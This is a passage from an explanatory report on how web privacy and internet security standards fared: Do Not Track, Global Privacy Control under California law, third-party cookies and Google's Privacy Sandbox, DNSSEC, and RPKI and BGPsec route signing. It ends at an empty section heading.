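In May 2012, Microsoft announced that Internet Explorer 10 would send the Do Not Track header, "DNT: 1", unless the user turned it off. Most people never change a browser's privacy settings, so this could have multiplied the number of users sending the signal. Advertisers objected that a default setting did not express a user's preference, and the designers of Do Not Track had meant it to record a deliberate choice. Roy Fielding, an Adobe scientist who co-edited the specification, changed the widely used Apache web server so that it deleted the header when it came from Internet Explorer 10. The change also discarded the signal from people who would have turned it on themselves.

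Microsoft kept Do Not Track on by default until April 2015. The dispute over this setting gave companies an excuse to ignore the signal, but it doesn't explain why they also ignored it when it came from browsers that left it off by default.

Early in 2013, Mozilla said its browser would block cookies from tracking companies, as Apple's already did. IAPP's *How Do Not Track Can Save the Online Ad Industry* credits this with making the industry more willing to negotiate. Before the group's May meeting in California, its co-chair, the law professor Peter Swire, proposed a compromise in which third parties would stop collecting tracking data from people who had actively turned the signal on, except for certain permitted uses. According to IAPP (2013), the sides still disagreed just before the meeting about browser defaults and what companies could collect after receiving the signal.

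They did not settle either point. That summer the group rejected a DAA proposal that would have let companies continue much of their existing data collection. Jonathan Mayer, a Stanford graduate student and one of the best-known advocates in the group, resigned in July, citing "the lack of a viable path to consensus". Swire left in August to join a government review of surveillance. The DAA withdrew in September, though several of its member associations stayed. Its letter quoted Mayer's resignation and advised the W3C to end the process.

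### Closing the group

The lack of a definition of tracking had been a real obstacle, and the remaining members eventually wrote one. W3C's *Tracking Compliance and Scope* (2019) describes tracking as collecting data about a user's activity "across multiple distinct contexts" and keeping, using or sharing that data outside the context it came from. A context is roughly the set of sites that one company controls. Even with the signal on, third parties could collect what they needed for billing, security, debugging, and limiting how often someone saw the same advertisement. The text had become a Candidate Recommendation in April 2016, but almost nobody adopted it.

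O'Neill described the problem as a loop. Servers ignored the signal because no regulator enforced it, and regulators would not enforce it because it was not a full W3C Recommendation. The W3C hesitated to make it one because browser makers had not implemented all of it, and browser makers saw no point in implementing the rest while servers ignored the signal.

The W3C closed the group on January 17, 2019. The closing notice, Jia (2019), gives the reason as "As adoption has not proceeded", and the header specification became a Note. In the debate over how to word the reason, Fielding (2018) objected that more than enough sites had implemented the header for it to advance, though that "was never a high bar". The group's chair thought third parties were a bigger obstacle than ordinary websites. Hils and colleagues cite a count of only nine companies that had publicly said they supported Do Not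 Track, while DuckDuckGo estimated in late 2018 that 23% of US adults had it turned on.

Narayanan thinks the industry lost nothing by failing to agree. He said in Stanford CIS's *How the tragic death of Do Not Track ruined the web* that the prospect of a federal law brought advertisers into the negotiations. When no law came, he said, the long talks helped them "to create the illusion of a voluntary self-regulatory process" and so made regulation seem unnecessary. The outcome fits this account, since tracking remained legal and profitable throughout, but it does not show that advertisers planned to stall. The DAA left publicly and asked the W3C to stop, which would be a strange choice if it wanted to maintain that illusion, and some advocates also wanted to end the talks so that regulators would step in. Whatever anyone intended, the advertisers could wait, and the advocates had no way to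 penalize them for it. Companies that profited from tracking kept tracking users who had turned the signal on, which makes this a clearer case of vendor capture than anything in the history of TLS or DMARC.

### How California gave the signal force

In October 2020, a group led by Ashkan Soltani of Georgetown Law and Sebastian Zimmeck of Wesleyan University published a draft of Global Privacy Control (GPC). Their partners included *The New York Times*, Mozilla and DuckDuckGo. A browser with GPC turned on adds the header "Sec-GPC: 1" to every request, which carries no more information than "DNT: 1" did.

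Unlike Do Not Track, Global Privacy Control invokes a legal right. The California Consumer Privacy Act, in force since January 2020 and stronger since January 2023, lets residents tell a business to stop selling their personal information or sharing it for targeted advertising. State regulations require businesses to accept a browser signal as such an instruction. The law covers companies that meet certain size thresholds, such as selling or sharing the data of at least 100,000 Californians a year. These companies may still use data about their own customers and pass it to contractors who agree not to use it for their own purposes.

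California has fined companies that failed to honor the signal. Sephora, a cosmetics retailer, paid $1.2 million in 2022, and Disney paid $2.75 million in February 2026 (The Record, *Big tech fails to opt out users requesting not to be tracked*). Disney had applied each GPC opt-out only to the device that sent it, even when the customer was signed in to a Disney account, according to the law firm Willkie (2026). In September 2025, the retailer Tractor Supply agreed to pay $1.35 million, partly because its website had not processed GPC (RiskTemplate, 2026). In March 2026, California fined PlayOn Sports, a youth sports company, $1.1 million for violations that included failing to honor opt-out signals (White & Case).

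These sums are small for Disney, but the settlement also requires the company to fix its opt-outs and report its progress to the attorney general every 60 days.

Other states have followed California. By November 2025, GPC was also binding in Colorado, Connecticut and New Jersey, according to *The Need for a (Research) Sandstorm through the Privacy Sandbox* (2025). Gilbert (2026), in *What to expect when you're expecting the Global Privacy Control*, counts 23 states with comprehensive privacy laws, more than half of which require or recommend that companies respect such signals.

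California's Opt Me Out Act, passed in 2025, requires browser makers to offer, from January 1, 2027, a setting that sends an opt-out signal. Apple added one to a test version of Safari in November 2026, but Heer (2026), in *Safari 27.3 Adds Support for Global Privacy Control*, found it switched off and "buried" among the advanced settings. The law breaks the loop that O'Neill described, but the setting will help only people who find it.

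### How many sites obey

Compliance rose sharply when California's stronger law took effect. *Two Steps Forward and One Step Back* (2023) examined about 25,000 popular websites and found that the number honoring GPC grew from 235 in November 2022 to 715 in January 2023. By November 2023 it had reached 814. But around the time the law changed, some sites removed their manual opt-out links without providing another way to opt out.

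Progress then slowed. *Websites' Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time* (Hausladen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined sites that appeared to sell or share data and that recorded visitors' privacy choices in a readable form. Of these sites, 44% correctly recorded a GPC opt-out in December 2023 and 45% did in April 2024.

Aziz and Wilson (2026), in *One String to Rule Them All*, visited nearly 8,000 popular sites from California in late 2025. Many sites use one of two advertising-industry interfaces to tell other companies whether a visitor has opted out. With GPC on, 47% of sites with the newer interface reported an opt-out, whereas Hausladen's team had found 15% in April 2024. The older interface showed no similar improvement, with 47% in this study and 50% in an earlier one, so the rise may only reflect sites finishing their setup of the newer interface.

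Even when a website records a choice correctly, the advertisers still have to receive it. Aziz and Wilson found that 83% of the advertisers in their baseline test never received a choice through either interface. Some could have read the GPC signal directly, but few tried. After an opt-out, 57% to 64% of the sites loaded fewer tracking pixels, depending on the method used, but only 5% to 7% stopped loading them entirely. Tracking has therefore decreased somewhat for people who opt out, but nobody has measured how much less data companies now hold about them.

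AI agents could make such losses more common. A browser can attach GPC to every request it sends, but an agent booking a trip may pass the traveler's details to a second agent, which passes them to a third. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes building privacy preferences into the protocols that agents use. Zimmeck, who helped create GPC, co-wrote the paper.

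The most alarming figures come from webXray, a company that audits websites and sells its services to lawyers who sue over privacy violations. It reported that 55% of the sites it checked in March 2026 set advertising cookies despite an opt-out, and that Google ignored opt-outs 86% of the time. 404 Media's *Google, Microsoft, Meta All Tracking You Even When You Opt Out* notes that all three companies took issue with the findings. California law restricts selling and sharing data, not setting cookies, so a cookie set after an opt-out is a reason to investigate but does not prove a violation.

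### Whether the law made the difference

Besides the law, another possible reason why GPC has done better than Do Not Track is that it restricts companies less. A company that receives the signal may keep tracking visitors on its own site, so complying is less of a burden than it would have been under the advocates' version of Do Not Track. But the compliance rules that the W3C group finally wrote for Do Not Track were also limited. They let sites use their own visitors' data and let third parties collect data for several purposes, and companies still ignored them.

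GPC's early history also counts against this explanation. In February 2021, when the signal already had its narrower meaning and the support of large publishers, Hils and colleagues found that fewer than ten websites had adopted it. GPC had been released only four months earlier, though, so slow adoption is not surprising. The jump between November 2022 and January 2023 is stronger evidence, because the signal stayed the same while the law changed, and Sephora had recently been fined.

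Many sites also buy consent software that can detect GPC automatically, so one supplier's update may change thousands of sites. This could explain how sites complied so quickly. The law is still part of the explanation, since companies buy the software largely to comply with privacy laws.

The best way to test whether the law makes companies honor a signal is to compare how the same company treats it in different places. MediaPost's *Many Businesses 'Selectively Ignore' Universal Opt-Outs, Senator Wyden Says* (August 2026) reported Wyden's complaint that many businesses disregard GPC when a visitor's internet address appears to be outside a state that requires them to honor it. If Wyden is right, these companies have working software and know what the signal means, but turn the software off where the law does not apply. A narrower definition or better software can't explain that difference.

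The law also settled who gets to define the request. In the W3C group, any definition needed the cooperation of companies that would lose money from it, but California's legislature could act without their consent. The legal definition still has gaps. On December 4, 2026, the state's privacy agency, CalPrivacy (2026), proposed rules that would name GPC and clarify how opt-out signals apply to profiles without a real name and to companies that match cookies with each other. Hundreds of sites were honoring the signal years before regulators addressed these points.

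A preference signal therefore depends on someone outside the standards body who can impose consequences for ignoring it. An unenforced law is not enough, as the false P3P codes showed, and California's occasional fines have so far brought only about half of the measured sites into compliance. Browser makers can also act as enforcers. After years of negotiation over Do Not Track, Mayer worked on Firefox's cookie blocking because, as he told AdExchanger in *Privacy Advocate Jonathan Mayer Has Had It With Do Not Track*, it "doesn't require everyone to agree on it". A browser can block tracking cookies without the tracking company's cooperation, but users still depend on the browser maker's willingness to block them.

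## Third-party cookies and Google's Privacy Sandbox

In February 1997, five years before P3P became a standard, the IETF told browser makers to refuse most tracking cookies unless the user chose otherwise. The leading browser makers ignored the rule. Two decades later, Safari and Firefox began blocking these cookies on their own initiative. Google, whose Chrome is the most widely used browser, promised for more than four years to do the same, then decided against it.

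### How a cookie follows a reader

Without cookies, a server would treat each request as the first, and an online shop would struggle to keep track of a customer's basket. The shop's own cookies are first-party, unlike the third-party cookies that advertising companies set on its pages. In the following example, the company ads.example places advertisements on many sites.

1. Ana reads an article about back pain on news.example. The page includes an advertisement, which her browser fetches from ads.example.
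2. Along with the image, ads.example sends a cookie containing the made-up identifier 7Q2.
3. The next day, Ana compares mortgages on loans.example, which also uses ads.example. Her browser requests the advertisement and sends back 7Q2, together with a header showing which site she is on.
4. The company adds the mortgage site to its record for 7Q2, which already lists the news site. If a site where Ana has given her name shares it with ads.example, the record is no longer anonymous.

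Browsers classify a cookie as first-party or third-party by its domain, not by who owns it. HTTP Archive gives the example of a company that owns both example.com and example.net. A login cookie from example.net counts as third-party when the user is on example.com, so a browser that blocks all third-party cookies may break sign-in.

### The rule that browser makers ignored

Netscape introduced cookies in 1994. David Kristol, an engineer at Bell Labs, led the small IETF group that began turning Netscape's design into a standard in December 1995, and he describes the work in *HTTP Cookies*. Two months in, a participant named Koen Holtman realized that third-party cookies could be used to profile people's browsing. The danger was still theoretical to the group, whose members barely knew that advertising networks existed. DoubleClick, which became one of the best known, had incorporated only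 in January 1996.

The group wrote that browsers must not accept or send cookies in third-party requests. A browser could offer a setting to allow them, but it had to be off by default. In August 1996, Paul Grand objected that this would hurt online commerce. Harald Alvestrand, an Area Director, replied that he could not see how advertising services would suffer much from being unable to track users. The IESG wanted even stricter privacy wording. The standard came out as RFC 2109 a year after Holtman's warning.

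Advertising networks then protested that the rule threatened their business. They had not known that the IETF was writing it, and Kristol concedes that the working group was perhaps remiss in not telling them. The group kept the rule, answering that networks could still deliver advertisements without third-party cookies and would lose only the ability to choose advertisements by tracking people.

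Netscape and Microsoft left third-party cookies on, which did not surprise Kristol. Both companies gave their browsers away and sold server software, so their paying customers were website owners, many of whom wanted revenue from targeted advertising. Netscape added a setting for refusing third-party cookies, but users rejected fewer than 1% of cookies in a count of more than a billion page views in 2001. One participant from a major vendor more or less told Kristol that the company would never support the standard, so there was no point in continuing.

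RFC 2965, a revised standard published in October 2000, kept the rule, and the vendors largely ignored it too. By then the harm was real. Earlier that year, DoubleClick's merger with Abacus Direct, a marketing database company, had led to a federal investigation after news that DoubleClick had compiled profiles of 100,000 people without their knowledge and intended to sell them.

The IETF eventually dropped the rule. *HTTP State Management Mechanism* (Barth, 2011) describes cookies "as they are actually used on the Internet" and reclassifies both earlier standards as historic. It calls third-party cookies "particularly worrisome" but endorses no policy on them. The change finally gave programmers an accurate description of how cookies worked, and users lost little because the old rule had never protected them.

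### Protection without a standard

Safari had long blocked some third-party cookies when Apple added Intelligent Tracking Prevention in 2017. This feature identified domains that appeared to track people across sites and restricted their cookies. Safari has blocked all third-party cookies by default since March 2020. Mozilla's Firefox began blocking cookies from a list of known trackers by default in September 2019. Neither Apple nor Mozilla ran an advertising business that depended on following people across other companies' websites, so blocking cost them little revenue.

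Firefox later went further and partitioned third-party cookies, keeping a separate set for each site the user visits. Ana's browser would then store one ads.example cookie for news.example and another for loans.example, and the company could not tell from them that both belonged to her. *Explaining CHIPS* (Rijo, 2026) describes a related feature that lets a company request a partitioned cookie. This is useful for services such as a support chat window, which has to remember the conversation on one site but doesn't need to recognize the customer on another.

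Blocking third-party cookies also caused problems. Alex Russell, a browser engineer who writes the blog Infrequently Noted (2024), points out that nearly every large single sign-on system relied on them. Browsers that removed them before replacements existed disrupted logins and pushed businesses toward phone apps, where Russell thinks tracking is generally worse.

The IETF has since followed the browser makers. *Cookies* (Bingler, 2026), a draft with editors from Google and Apple, recommends that browsers restrict third-party cookies as much as "compatibility constraints permit". This wording lets each browser maker decide how many broken websites to accept. The IESG approved the text as a Proposed Standard in December 2025 and reported no controversy over particular points (IESG, 2025), but it was still a draft in November 2026.

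### Google's changing plans

Google's position was different because it both makes Chrome and sells advertising across the web. In January 2020, it said it would remove third-party cookies from Chrome within two years. Its Privacy Sandbox, a set of new browser features, would replace them in advertising, measurement and fraud prevention. Google said it aimed to reduce tracking across sites while keeping online content free to read.

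| Date | Google's announcement or action |
|---|---|
| January 2020 | Removal within two years |
| June 2021 | Removal postponed to late 2023 |
| July 2022 | Removal postponed to the second half of 2024 |
| January 2024 | Chrome blocks third-party cookies for 1% of users as a test |
| April 2024 | Removal postponed to early 2025 |
| July 2024 | Cookies stay, but Chrome will ask every user to choose |
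| April 2025 | Chrome will not ask users after all |
| October 2025 | Google retires most of the Privacy Sandbox |

The plan had been close to completion. In November 2023, Chrome's engineers posted a formal notice of removal, *Intent to Deprecate & Remove* (Hofmann, 2023). Google's *Preparing for the end of third-party cookies* told website owners to expect Chrome to block these cookies for all users from the third quarter of 2024, if the UK's competition regulator had no remaining concerns.

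### Topics and the objections to it

Topics was the Sandbox's replacement for choosing advertisements by interest. It succeeded FLoC, which Google tested in 2021 and which put people with similar browsing histories into numbered groups. With Topics, Chrome did the profiling on the user's own device:

1. Each week, Chrome matched the sites Ana visited to a public list of about 470 subjects, such as fitness or travel, and kept her top five.
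2. When ads.example asked for her interests on news.example, Chrome returned up to three topics, one for each of the previous three weeks.
3. For each site and week, Chrome picked one of the five at random. In 5% of cases, it substituted a random subject from the full list.
4. A company received a genuine topic only if it had recently been present on a site about that subject while Ana was there.

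The company would learn that Ana might be interested in fitness, but not that she had read about back pain. This was much less than it could learn from a cookie. However, Safari gave advertisers neither the cookie nor the topic, so Topics improved privacy only compared with Chrome at the time.

Topics could also help sites identify people. Suppose that news.example and loans.example compare records. In any week, the chance that both receive the same genuine topic for Ana is 0.95 × 0.95 × 1/5, or about 18%. For two strangers with different interests, it is usually far lower. One match is weak evidence, but matches over many weeks could suggest that two accounts belong to the same person, especially someone with unusual interests. Mozilla objected that a system could protect the average user without protecting every individual. Apple's browser team also opposed the feature. In January 2023,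 the W3C's Technical Architecture Group (TAG), a small committee that reviews new web features, concluded that users would not sufficiently understand or control what Chrome revealed. It asked Google not to proceed, but Google began releasing Topics that July.

The dispute over First-Party Sets took a similar course. The proposal let a company declare several domains as related, so that its own content could use its cookies across them. Samsung's *The State of Online Tracking Pt3* (2022) quotes the proposal's defense that one domain still could not read another's cookies. But a wide enough set would have brought back tracking among its members, and Samsung noted that the proposal no longer required them to have a common owner. The TAG called the proposal "harmful to the web in its current form", according to AdExchanger's *Influential W3C Working Group Calls Privacy Sandbox Proposal ‘Harmful’*.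 Google revised it, renamed it Related Website Sets and released it too.

### The competition case

Rival advertising companies objected to the plan for a different reason. Without third-party cookies, ads.example could no longer connect Ana's visits to different sites. Google would still know what she searched for on Google and watched on YouTube, because it owns both sites and many people use them while signed in. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened an investigation in January 2021. Its final decision, CMA (2025), restates three concerns: Google could restrict rivals' tracking while keeping its own, use Chrome to favor its own advertising services, and deny users a real choice about how it used their data.

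In February 2022, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) accepted legally binding commitments from Google. Google had to consult other companies, involve the CMA and the UK's data protection authority in designing the Privacy Sandbox, and avoid favoring its own advertising business. Once it removed third-party cookies, it would also have to limit its use of personal data in that business.

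Google maintained that its approach "supports healthy competition across the industry while improving user privacy", according to AdExchanger's *The CMA Wants Updated Privacy Sandbox Commitments From Google By Next Month*. It could point out that Apple and Mozilla had blocked the same cookies while offering advertisers much less in return. But neither competed on Google's scale with the companies that would lose data. Rivals also had reason to worry because publishers in the CMA's tests earned materially less with the Sandbox tools than with cookies.

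The CMA allowed Google to remove the cookies on the condition that Google protect rivals, but no regulator set a deadline for protecting users. The competition problem disappeared when Google dropped the plan. All 15 respondents to the CMA's consultation still opposed releasing Google from its commitments, partly because Google might change its mind again. The CMA released Google on October 17, 2025, the same day Google announced that it would retire Topics, Related Website Sets and eight other technologies. James Rosewell, whose group Movement for an Open Web had brought the complaint, called the decision "a victory for the Open Web" in MediaPost's *Google 'Released' From CMA Privacy Sandbox Commitments*. The data protection authority had been much less pleased when Google decided to keep the cookies.

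Google's *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies* gives low adoption as one reason for the retirements. Fewer than 20% of sites had adopted Protected Audience, the Sandbox's tool for showing people ads based on their earlier visits. But website owners had little reason to invest in replacements for third-party cookies when Google kept postponing the cookies' removal and then cancelled it. Google also retired IP Protection, which would have hidden users' internet addresses from some trackers. Companies can use those addresses to help recognize people who have turned off third-party cookies.

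### Was this vendor capture?

The response to RFC 2109 was capture in the broad sense. Netscape and Microsoft were large enough to decide the outcome by ignoring the standard, so users who kept their browser's default settings did not get the protection the IETF had written for them.

Google's case is less clear. It did not capture the W3C, whose reviewers publicly opposed its proposals, and it did not break a finished standard by keeping the cookies, since the 2011 text allowed any policy. Google did benefit from the decision, because its advertising services could go on using cookies on other companies' sites and it avoided limits on personal data that would have taken effect once the cookies were removed. Chrome's users went without a default protection that Safari's users had. But Google's rivals also benefited, and had lobbied for this result. The evidence does not show that Google planned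 it from the start, and a company that wanted only to keep the cookies would not have needed to spend years building replacements. It is fairer to say that Google controlled a decision in which it had a large financial interest, and that the standards bodies had no way to overrule it.

The W3C could review Google's designs and refuse to make them standards. This had some effect, because websites could never rely on Topics in every browser. The W3C also gave competing browser makers a place to develop shared replacements. Winaero's *Google turns off key Privacy Sandbox technologies* (2025) reports that a W3C-led standard will replace Google's system for measuring whether an advertisement led to a purchase.

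The W3C could not change Chrome's default. *Third Party Cookies Must Be Removed* (Guy, Appelquist and Beeman, 2024) set out the TAG's agreed position four days after Google's July 2024 reversal. It called on all browsers to drop the cookies and asked for a "strict timeline", but Google kept them. The W3C also could not resolve the conflict between privacy and competition, because that would have required restricting what Google did with data from its own services, which only regulators had the power to do.

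## Securing names and routes: DNSSEC and signed internet routing

Before a browser can open a TLS connection, it has to look up the site's numerical address in DNS, the directory of domains. A series of networks then carries the data to that address. The designers of DNS and internet routing assumed that participants would be honest, so an attacker can forge a DNS answer, and a network can falsely claim to be the route to someone else's addresses. The IETF has published standards to guard against both. Fewer than one domain in ten uses the DNS standard, while signatures now cover most internet routes.

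### Forged answers from DNS

Most devices look up domain names through a resolver, a server usually run by an internet provider or a company such as Google. The resolver gets the address from the domain's own servers and keeps a copy in its cache for later requests. In 1990, a researcher reported that an attacker could plant a false address in that cache. Everyone who used the resolver to look up that domain would then reach the attacker's machine, and nothing on their screens would look wrong. Geoff Huston, chief scientist at APNIC, the Asia-Pacific registry for internet addresses, recounts the report in APNIC's *Calling time on DNSSEC?* (2024).

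The IETF published its first standard for signing DNS records, the DNS Security Extensions (DNSSEC), in January 1997, but almost nobody used it. The design required a parent such as .com to sign the keys of every domain below it and send the signatures back, so changing .com's key would have meant updating millions of domains. A 2005 redesign solved this by having the parent store only a short fingerprint of each domain's key. But the new version let outsiders list every name in a registry's database, which some European registries would not accept, and the IETF did not publish a remedy until 2008.

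That summer, the researcher Dan Kaminsky revealed a much faster way to poison a cache. A forger has to answer before the real server does and guess a number between 0 and 65,535 that the resolver attached to its question. Until then, a forger who answered too late usually had to wait hours for the cached answer to expire before trying again. Kaminsky's attack asked for made-up names such as 1.bank.example and 2.bank.example, and each new name gave the forger another try immediately. The forged replies also listed false servers for all of bank.example, so one success let the forger answer for the whole domain. Software makers released a coordinated patch that randomized a second number, which made guessing tens of thousands of times harder. The patch left the underlying weakness in place, and the scare renewed the push for DNSSEC. The operators of the DNS root, the top of the naming system,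 signed it in July 2010.

### The chain of signatures

Suppose Ana's resolver looks up bank.example.

1. The resolver's software includes the root's public key. It uses this key to verify the root's records, one of which holds a fingerprint of the key for .example.
2. It fetches the .example key, confirms that it matches the fingerprint, and uses it to verify a fingerprint of the bank's key.
3. It fetches the bank's key, confirms the match, and uses it to verify the signature on the bank's address.
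4. If every check succeeds, Ana gets the address. If a signature is wrong or has expired, she gets an error. If .example has a signed statement that the bank has no fingerprint on file, the resolver treats the domain as unsigned and accepts its answers unchecked.

Replacing the root's key is delicate, because a resolver that lacks the new one can no longer verify anything. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), which coordinates the domain name system, has done it only twice. ICANN postponed the first change from 2017 to October 2018 because many operators had not updated their systems. The second took place on October 11, 2026. Japan's domain registry, JPRS, reported in *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026) that it went to plan, though some systems had problems.

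### How many domains sign and how many users check

*Measuring the Deployment of DNSSEC Bootstrapping Using Authenticated Signals* (Misell, Steurer and colleagues, 2025) scanned 287.6 million domains drawn from registries' files, lists of popular sites and public certificate logs. Only 5.5% had a complete and correct chain of signatures. Another 0.2% had a broken chain, so about one in 25 of the domains with DNSSEC switched on was failing. The scan missed part of some large national registries, including Germany's and the Netherlands'. *Towards an Industry Best Practice for DS Automation* (Jantzen and Thomassen, 2025) reports a higher share among popular sites, at 18% of the top 1,000 domains, and a share of 50% to 70% of all domains in some places.

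More users have resolvers that check signatures. APNIC estimated the share at 35.14% at the end of February 2026, according to ICANN's *DNSSEC and Security Workshop (1 of 3)* (2026). APNIC's *How we measure* (2023) explains that APNIC places online advertisements with a script that makes the browser look up a name with a deliberately invalid signature. If no answer arrives, all of that user's resolvers must be checking signatures.

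Resolvers can only verify answers for domains that are signed. In May 2024, 27 years after the first DNSSEC standard, Huston estimated that resolvers verify a signature in about 1% of lookups. He based the estimate on APNIC's data and Cloudflare's finding that 3.2% of queries were for signed names.

### Why so few domain owners sign

Huston's explanation is that the people who do the work aren't the ones who benefit. Domain owners have to manage keys, and DNS operators have to handle larger answers, which sometimes no longer fit into a single packet. Users of validating resolvers benefit, but even their browsers normally can't detect whether anyone checked the answer. Browsers therefore have to verify the site another way, and TLS already provides one. If a forged answer sends Ana to the wrong machine, which signing would have prevented, her browser still shows a warning because that machine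 has no valid certificate for bank.example.

Signing also creates a new way for domains to go offline without an attack. On May 5, 2026, DENIC, which runs Germany's .de, was carrying out a routine key change when a bug in its own software made most of its signatures invalid. Access to .de domains was severely restricted for about three hours, according to DENIC's *Final Report* (2026). *When DNSSEC goes wrong* (Neuteboom, Elmerot and Worsley, 2026) explains that Cloudflare's resolver had to reject the answers because the standard requires it. The answers were genuine, and users whose resolvers ignored DNSSEC could still reach the sites. Two months later, a failed key change caused the same kind of outage for Albania's .al (Cloudflare, 2026).

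Google, Amazon, Facebook and Microsoft had not signed their main domains with DNSSEC when Huston wrote his essay. CircleID's *Registrars Must Offer DNSSEC, but Fewer Than One in Ten Use It* reports that only 9.46% of 698 domain sellers had enabled DNSSEC on their own domains, although ICANN's rules require them to offer it to customers. One reader of Huston's essay commented that the cybercrime industry "runs just as well whether DNSSEC is present or not". Gutmann (2025), in *Against against DNS*, traces this criticism to essays that Thomas Ptacek wrote in 2007.

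### The case for DNSSEC

Defenders reply that TLS depends on DNS. A certificate issuer uses a DNS lookup to check that an applicant controls a domain. An attacker who can forge the answer to that lookup can obtain a genuine certificate for the bank, and Ana's browser will then show no warning. Email has a similar problem, because the records behind SPF, DKIM and DMARC are in DNS.

The industry has accepted part of this argument. In 2025, certificate issuers voted 25 to 0, with one abstention, to require themselves to check DNSSEC wherever a domain has it (CA/Browser Forum, *Ballot SC-085v2*, 2025). A parallel rule for email certificates took effect in March 2026 (CA/Browser Forum, *Ballot SMC014*, 2025). These rules give domain owners more reason to sign. A bank that signs its domain now gets some protection against false certificates even if none of its customers' resolvers validate DNSSEC,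 because the certificate issuers check the signatures themselves.

The IETF had earlier tried to make DNSSEC more valuable with DANE, a 2012 standard that let site owners publish their TLS keys in signed DNS records. This could have made certificate issuers unnecessary. Huston thinks it might have succeeded in the mid-1990s, but by the time it appeared, browsers and websites were too invested in certificates to switch.

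Defenders also argue that signing is difficult mainly because of how companies sell it. An owner often has to copy the key's fingerprint by hand from one company's website to another's. Seven of the 20 largest DNS operators in Misell's scan did not offer DNSSEC at all, and others treat it as an advanced or paid extra, according to the paper on the scan. GoDaddy, the largest, had 0.2% of its domains signed. Google Domains and the French host OVH turned signing on by default, so owners didn't have to choose it, and had about 45% and 44% of their domains signed.

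Software can now do the copying. The domain's DNS operator publishes the new fingerprint in a signed record, and the registry retrieves it. Switzerland, Sweden and several other countries already do this, and the IETF published operating advice in 2026 (Sheng and Thomassen, *Operational Recommendations for DNSSEC Delegation Signer (DS) Automation*). But .com, which has 42% of the world's domains, needs ICANN's approval first, according to APNIC's *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026). In October 2026, ICANN opened a consultation on the security requirements.

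The critics are probably right about ordinary websites so far, since a small shop gained little from signing and risked an outage. Automation reduces that risk and the rule for issuers adds a benefit, but neither guarantees wide adoption. Nobody has measured how many forged answers DNSSEC has stopped, so its supporters cannot point to a fall in attacks.

### How Pakistan Telecom took YouTube offline

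The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks, each with its own number. They use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce to their neighbors which blocks of addresses they can reach. The neighbors pass each announcement on, adding their own numbers to the path it lists. When two announcements overlap, routers follow the one for the smaller block. BGP has no built-in way to check whether the network at the start of the path has any right to the addresses.

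*YouTube Hijacking*, by RIPE NCC, the address registry for Europe and the Middle East, reconstructs the events of February 24, 2008. YouTube was announcing a range of 1,024 addresses. Pakistan wanted to block the site, and at 18:47 UTC Pakistan Telecom announced a smaller range of 256 of those addresses, including all three that the site used. Its carrier, PCCW Global, passed the announcement to the rest of the world. Within two minutes it had spread as far as it ever would, and YouTube's traffic was flowing to Pakistan.

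YouTube responded after 80 minutes by announcing the same 256 addresses, which recovered only some of the traffic. Eleven minutes later it announced two even more specific blocks of 128 addresses. The incident ended at 21:01, when PCCW withdrew Pakistan Telecom's routes. A similar accident had disrupted much of the internet in 1997, so the danger was already familiar. TLS could have prevented Pakistan Telecom from impersonating YouTube but could not have restored access to the videos.

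### Signing where a route starts

The Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI), which the IETF standardized in 2012 and 2013, lets the holder of an address block sign a statement of which network may announce the block and the smallest pieces that network may announce separately. Other networks download these statements and compare them with the announcements they receive. An announcement that contradicts a statement is classed as invalid, and a network can drop it. If no statement covers an announcement, it is classed as unknown and networks still accept it.

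If YouTube had signed its block and PCCW had dropped invalid routes, the false announcement would have stopped at PCCW without any other network having to act. This is why large carriers matter so much. AT&T began dropping invalid routes from other networks in 2019, and the international carriers Telia and NTT followed in 2020. Each time, networks that had already signed their blocks gained protection across a large part of the internet, which gave the rest a better reason to sign.

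By May 1, 2024, about 11 years after the standard, signed statements covered more than half of the routes for IPv4, the older and still dominant address system (Madory and Snijders, 2024, *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone*). Job Snijders estimated in a mailing-list message that 70% of traffic was going to destinations with a valid signature. By late July 2026, the share of IPv4 routes covered had risen to 65.58%, according to figures from the carrier Hurricane Electric in Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes* (2026).

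Large resolvers did not have the same effect on DNSSEC. Google's public resolver has validated signatures since 2013, but most domain owners still did not sign their domains. One likely reason for the difference is that TLS makes DNSSEC largely redundant but does not do the same for route signing. Another is that mistakes in route signing often do less harm. When a route's signed statement expires, the route is treated as unknown and keeps working, whereas a domain with expired signatures becomes unreachable for everyone whose resolver validates them. A signed statement that names the wrong network can still take a company offline.

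Governments added pressure fairly late. In 2024, the FCC proposed that the largest US broadband providers file plans for securing their routes, and the White House published a roadmap that recommended signing and checking routes. Both came after the halfway point or within weeks of it, so they can't explain the earlier growth, although the FCC had been asking about routing security since 2022. Kentik reports that Chinese networks signed the vast majority of their routes within weeks. Such a change is much easier to coordinate in China because a few state-owned carriers dominate its internet.

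The share of routes with signed records overstates the protection, because networks still have to check routes against those records. Ipregistry cites research finding that only 12.3% of networks were fully protected against invalid routes and 36.2% did no checking. Kentik, a network monitoring company, credits RPKI with contributing to a decline in major disruptions. That is plausible for accidents like Pakistan Telecom's, but other improvements in how carriers filter routes could also have helped.

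### Why path signing needs nearly everyone

RPKI verifies only which network a path starts from. An attacker can pass this check by announcing a false path that starts at YouTube's network and leads directly to the attacker's. BGPsec, an IETF standard since 2017, is meant to prevent this. Each network signs the path so far together with the number of the network it is sending the path to, so nobody can add or remove a step unnoticed.

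BGPsec's chain of signatures ends at the first network that does not take part. If half of all networks adopted BGPsec at random, a path through four networks would have about a 6% chance of full protection (0.5⁴). At 90% adoption, the chance would be 66%. Adoption by the big carriers would improve these odds, since they appear on many paths. But networks would have to keep accepting unsigned routes for years, and an attacker could send one of those.

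*BGP Security in Partial Deployment* (2013), published before the BGPsec standard was finished, surveyed 100 network operators about how they would choose between routes, then modeled what path signing would achieve under the most popular policies. It found that path signing would add "only meagre benefits" to origin checks while only some networks used it. An operator who prefers a cheap unsigned route to an expensive signed one gets no security from the signature. The study also found that mixing old and new protocols could create new weaknesses. Routers would need more memory and computing power, so the first adopters would spend a lot for very little added security. Hardly any network has deployed BGPsec.

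### A path check that works in pairs

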